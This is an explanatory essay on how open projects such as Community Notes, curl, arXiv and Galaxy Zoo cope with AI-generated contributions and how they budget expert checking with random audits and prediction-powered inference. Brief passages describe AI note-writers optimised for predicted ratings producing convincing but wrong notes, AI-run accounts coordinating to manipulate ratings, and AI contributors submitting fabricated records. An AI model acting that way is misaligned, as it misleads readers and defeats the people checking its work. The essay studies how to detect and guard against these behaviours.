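AI can write notes that people with opposing views like. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to combine several existing notes on a post into many new versions. A second model, trained on millions of past ratings, picked the version that a group with mixed views was most likely to find helpful. In a test on 100 posts, people preferred the AI's note to the best existing one 75% of the time.

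That result concerns how helpful people found the notes, not how accurate they were. The system chose notes by their predicted ratings, so it could also learn to write notes that are convincing but wrong. It also started from notes that people had researched, whereas an AI writing about a new post has to find its own evidence. X lets AI writers publish more notes if their earlier ones were rated well, but the raters may not check the sources.

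Coordinated raters could still change the outcome. In the example above, attackers on one side could hide the note that both sides like by rating it "not helpful". If they make up a fifth of that side's raters, that side's average falls from 0.75 to 0.60, and the note's score drops to 0.375, below the threshold.

Promoting the partisan note is harder. The attackers must first rate ordinary notes as the second side does, so that the model places their accounts on that side. They can then rate the partisan note "helpful". To lift its score from 0.20 to 0.40, they must raise the second side's average from 0.10 to 0.50, which requires their accounts to make up about 44% of that side's raters. These are shares of the people who rate one note, so a few dozen accounts could be enough on a post that gets little attention. AI agents would make such accounts cheaper to run, despite X's rule that only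 people may rate.

### Do these projects show a common pattern?

In at least three of these cases, AI has reduced the effort of submitting work faster than the effort of checking it. The evidence is strongest for curl, where the developers recorded both the reports and the hours they took. The number of papers facing arXiv's moderators doubled in two years. On the Erdős problems, experts had to read about 15 proposed solutions for each one that answered the intended question, until formal proofs replaced part of the checking. AI can also write any number of Community Notes, which people still have to rate, but the concern there is mostly a prediction.

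Projects have responded in several ways. Some made it harder to contribute, as arXiv did with endorsements and X did by making AI writers earn the right to contribute. Others relied on evidence that a program can check, such as a Lean proof. Curl's most important changes were different: its developers closed the project to reports for a month, counted fewer faults as vulnerabilities and asked the public to help with the checking.

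Demanding evidence also deters fewer people than it used to. Writing a reproducer was once among the hardest parts of reporting a vulnerability, but Stenberg says in *ignore the slop* (2026) that it now takes "a prompt or two". Requiring a reproducer will still save a project time on each report, but the project shouldn't expect fewer reports.

These cases are weak evidence about which rules work. Projects that handled AI contributions easily had less reason to write about them, so the examples probably make the problem look more common than it is. curl and arXiv also applied each new rule to everyone at once, while AI models were changing from month to month. If arXiv had introduced its monthly limit in half of its subject areas first, it could have compared the moderators' workload between the two halves.

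## How should a project spend limited expert time?

A project should set aside some expert time for checking randomly chosen work before it spends the rest on work that looks doubtful. If experts check only the items on which contributors disagree, they will miss errors that all the contributors share.

Suppose a project has 100,000 pictures from automatic cameras and wants to know how many contain an animal. Nine AI models can label every picture cheaply, but experts have time to check only about 1,000.

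### Sending only disagreements to experts

The usual rule is to accept an answer if all the models agree and to send the rest to an expert. If the nine models behaved like those that Kohli tested on sentence pairs, the project would get these results:

| | Pictures | Majority answer wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine models agree | 31,900 | 9.1% | 2,900 |
| The models disagree | 68,100 | 36.9% | 25,100 |

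Disagreements are a good place to look for errors, but there would be 68 times as many disagreements as the experts could check. With 1,000 checks, the experts would correct only about 370 errors.

More expert time wouldn't catch the 2,900 unanimous errors, which make up 2.9% of all the pictures, because under this rule no expert would see them. The project also couldn't estimate how many there were.

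Camera pictures would probably cause fewer disagreements than Kohli's sentence pairs, so the experts might get through more of the queue. They would still have to check some items at random to find errors that every contributor made.

### Correcting AI labels with a random sample

Random checks can measure the AI's error rate and also correct an estimate based on AI labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of the same name for making this correction. The method builds on a technique that survey statisticians already used.

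Suppose the models do much better on the camera pictures than Kohli's did on sentences, and their majority vote finds animals in 30% of the 100,000 pictures. Experts check 500 pictures at random. In 25 of them (5%) the AI reported an animal that wasn't there, and in five (1%) it missed one. The AI therefore overstated the share of pictures with animals by 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 30% − 4% = 26%.

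The 95% interval around this estimate is

± 1.96 × √(d/n + a/N)

Here n is the number of checked pictures and N is the number with only an AI label. In this example, the variance of the AI's errors, d, is 0.06 − 0.04² = 0.0584, counting a false alarm as +1, a miss as −1 and a correct label as 0. The variance of the AI's labels, a, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Because N is large, the second term hardly matters, and the interval is about 2.1 points either way.

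If the project ignored the AI and used only the experts' 500 answers, the interval would be 3.8 points either way. It would be wider because the number of pictures with animals varies a lot from sample to sample, while the correction depends only on the AI's mistakes, which are much rarer. Without the AI labels, the experts would have to check about 1,600 pictures to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one.

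Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real data. The method needed 189 human labels instead of 449 to show that more than 20% of the galaxies in Galaxy Zoo 2 have spiral arms. In a study of gene expression, it needed 764 labels instead of 900. In every application, the interval based on uncorrected AI labels did not contain the true value. However, the "true" labels for the galaxies came from volunteers, so the method would reproduce their tendency to miss faint spiral arms.

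The method can work even if the AI's labels are inaccurate or errors aren't independent. But *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the experts must check a random sample, and that the AI must label those items without having learned from the experts' answers to them. If the project trained its AI on the 500 checked pictures and then counted errors on the same pictures, the AI would look too accurate and the correction would probably be too small.

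Very poor AI labels make the basic method worse than using the experts alone. If the AI's 30% were unrelated to which pictures contained animals, the interval would widen to 5.6 points. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) fixes this with a weight, chosen from the data, that moves the result towards the experts-only estimate when the AI labels are uninformative.

The correction applies only to the total. About 6,000 of the 100,000 labels would still be wrong, and the project wouldn't know which ones. That is fine for estimating how common animals are, but not for finding every picture of a rare one.

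### When an AI judge saves little expert time

A project may also want to know how often a contributor is right, and it could ask an AI judge to assess all of the contributor's work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this saves at most half of the expert checks if the judge's verdicts match the expert's at least half the time, but no more often than the contributor is right. This limit applies to every unbiased method that uses a uniform random sample of expert checks and yes-or-no verdicts.

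How much expert time a judge saves depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the expert's. At best, each expert check is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) checks without the judge. Suppose a contributor has submitted 1,000 labels and 100 are wrong. A judge flags 50 of the wrong labels and 50 of the right ones, so its verdicts are correct 90% of the time. The correlation is 0.44, so 500 expert checks would be worth at most about 620 without the judge. If the judge instead flagged all 100 wrong labels and 100 right ones, it would still be correct 90% of the time, but the 500 checks would be worth up to 900.

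A judge's high rate of agreement with an expert can be misleading. If a contributor is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves everything will agree with the expert on 95% of that contributor's work, but it will save no expert time.

The limit doesn't apply to the camera pictures because the project was estimating a share (26%), not the accuracy of a contributor as good as the AI. The AI matched the expert on 94% of the pictures, and its labels more than tripled the value of each expert check.

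A better judge also raises the limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the contributor, each expert check could be worth up to four made without the judge. This may happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. In tests with real models, though, Dorner and colleagues found that the judge more than halved the number of expert checks needed only when a strong model judged a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a project uses. It also applies to human crowd workers who stand in for experts.

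### How volunteers and classifiers share the work

Galaxy Zoo has long had to ration its volunteers' time in a similar way. *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* (Beck, Scarlata and colleagues, 2018) replayed votes from Galaxy Zoo 2 to test a way of dividing the work between volunteers and a classifier. Volunteers classified galaxies first, and the software gave more weight to people who had done well on galaxies with expert labels. Galaxies with a clear result left the queue and became training examples for the classifier. The classifier retrained every night, and once it was accurate enough, it took over the galaxies it could classify with confidence.

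Weighting the volunteers' votes made the project nearly five times as fast, and the results matched the original labels 95.7% of the time. Adding the classifier made it at least eight times as fast but lowered the agreement to 93.1%.

Later rounds of Galaxy Zoo used classifiers to choose which galaxies volunteers should focus on. A 2019 *Galaxy Zoo* paper found that a classifier needed fewer labelled galaxies if volunteers labelled the ones most informative for training it. The maximum reduction ranged from 35% to 60%, depending on the feature. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) asked for 40 classifications of each informative galaxy and five of each of the others. Its classifier predicted the volunteers' answers about as accurately as 5 to 15 more volunteers would have.

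In the Cosmic Dawn round of *Galaxy Zoo*, which ran from October 2022 to May 2023, at least 40 volunteers classified each of the first 16,671 images. For the next 30,676, a classifier called Zoobot removed an image from the queue if it predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than a fifth of volunteers would see any features in it. Zoobot removed 78% of these images early, including 528 that no volunteer saw. The average image in this group needed 14 classifications instead of 40, which saved about 800,000 classifications in total.

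### What happened to the rare objects

Zoobot's rule depended only on whether a galaxy had features, and the classifier didn't predict rare objects such as gravitational lenses. The Cosmic Dawn team therefore showed volunteers 22,587 of the incompletely classified galaxies again in a phone app and asked only whether each one contained a lens. Experts accepted 57 lens candidates from the whole project, though many were only possible lenses. More than a third of the candidates, 21, came only from this second look.

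The second look took at most about 226,000 votes, because the app removed each image after ten votes, or after six if they were all "no". That used up less than a third of the 800,000 classifications the project had saved.

A random sample can show how many rare objects a classifier misses. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C* (2025) describes an early search of about 1.1 million Euclid images, in which volunteers looked at the images the models ranked highest and at 40,000 random ones. The random images contained ten sure or probable lenses that no model had selected, compared with 487 among the models' selections. If the sample was representative, the models missed about 270 lenses in the full set, with a plausible range of 130 to 500. At that estimate, the models would have found about two-thirds of all the lenses, close to the 70% that *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A* (2025)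 estimates.

Volunteers also missed lenses, rejecting one with a faint arc and another far from the centre of the picture. An expert saw a random image only if volunteers had flagged it, so the estimate of 270 may be too low.

Giving machines all the easy work can also make it harder for new volunteers to start. Zooniverse warns that they may find the remaining tasks too hard, and it recommends training tasks. This doesn't always happen, since volunteers in the Cosmic Dawn round shared the work more evenly than in an earlier round of similar size.

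### A layered plan for 1,000 checks

The camera project could combine these methods in five layers:

| Layer | Expert checks | Contributors it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Program checks | None | Careless |
| Duplicate detection | None | Correlated, or strategic with many accounts |
| Random audit | 500 | All kinds, including those who share errors |
| Audit by consequence | 300 | Strategic |
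| Escalation of disagreements | 200 | Careless, and careful people who make occasional mistakes |

**Program checks** come first because they use no expert time. A program can reject impossible dates, missing files and labels that aren't on the list, and it can score gold items. If a sound verifier exists for the whole result, the project may not need the other layers.

The project has to **detect duplicates** before it counts votes, so that each group of copies gets only one vote. It groups contributions by operator and by model, and looks for accounts that make the same mistakes on gold items. This layer will still miss different models that share errors.

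**The random audit** shows how much error remains, whatever its cause. There is no formula for dividing the checks, but giving the audit about half of the 1,000 is a reasonable starting point for this project. An audit of that size has an interval of 2.1 points. Using all 1,000 checks would narrow it only to 1.5 points, and using 100 would widen it to 4.7.

**The audit by consequence** covers labels that could change a conclusion, such as the only record of a rare species in a park. A contributor who wants a particular result has to alter labels that affect it, so experts are more likely to find deception in this audit than in a random sample. The project should calculate the 4-point correction from the random checks only.

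**Escalation** comes last because reviewing disagreements can take up any amount of expert time. Some disagreements will remain even after expert review. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (2026) reports that an average of ten experts graded each final candidate. *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* (2026), a related study, found that both researchers and volunteers disagreed considerably about the intermediate candidates. It suggests giving each candidate a calibrated probability of being a lens, which is more honest than forcing a verdict.

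The division of expert time changes if contributors submit whole analyses. If reviewing one takes as long as checking 100 pictures, the project has time for only ten reviews. Even if experts reviewed five randomly chosen analyses and found nothing wrong, the error rate could still be 45%. The project should then rely more on programs that rerun the code, and use most of its reviews on the most important analyses.

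### When to stop accepting work

The project should decide in advance what would make it stop, because turning work away will be harder once results depend on it. Suppose the pictures arrive in ten batches of 10,000, experts check 50 random pictures from each, and the study can tolerate an error rate of 10%. The project could pause whenever ten or more of the 50 labels checked in a batch are wrong.

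If the true error rate stays at 6%, the chance of a false alarm over all ten batches is less than 1%. If a model update raises the rate to 30%, the project has a 96% chance of noticing in the first affected batch. A rise to 15% would have only about a one-in-five chance of triggering the rule in each batch, so the project should also watch the running total.

A project should respond more strictly to a fabricated record than to an ordinary mistake. One confirmed case is enough reason to suspend the operator's accounts and recheck their earlier work, including labels that had already passed. If a model, rather than its operator, is at fault, the project should suspend everyone who uses the same setup until it understands the cause.

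The project should also slow down if important records arrive faster than experts can check them. It has 300 checks for the records that could most affect the conclusion, or 30 per batch. If a batch contains 60 records that could change the conclusion, the project can find more experts, accept batches half as often, or publish without the unchecked records. It shouldn't treat unchecked records as verified.
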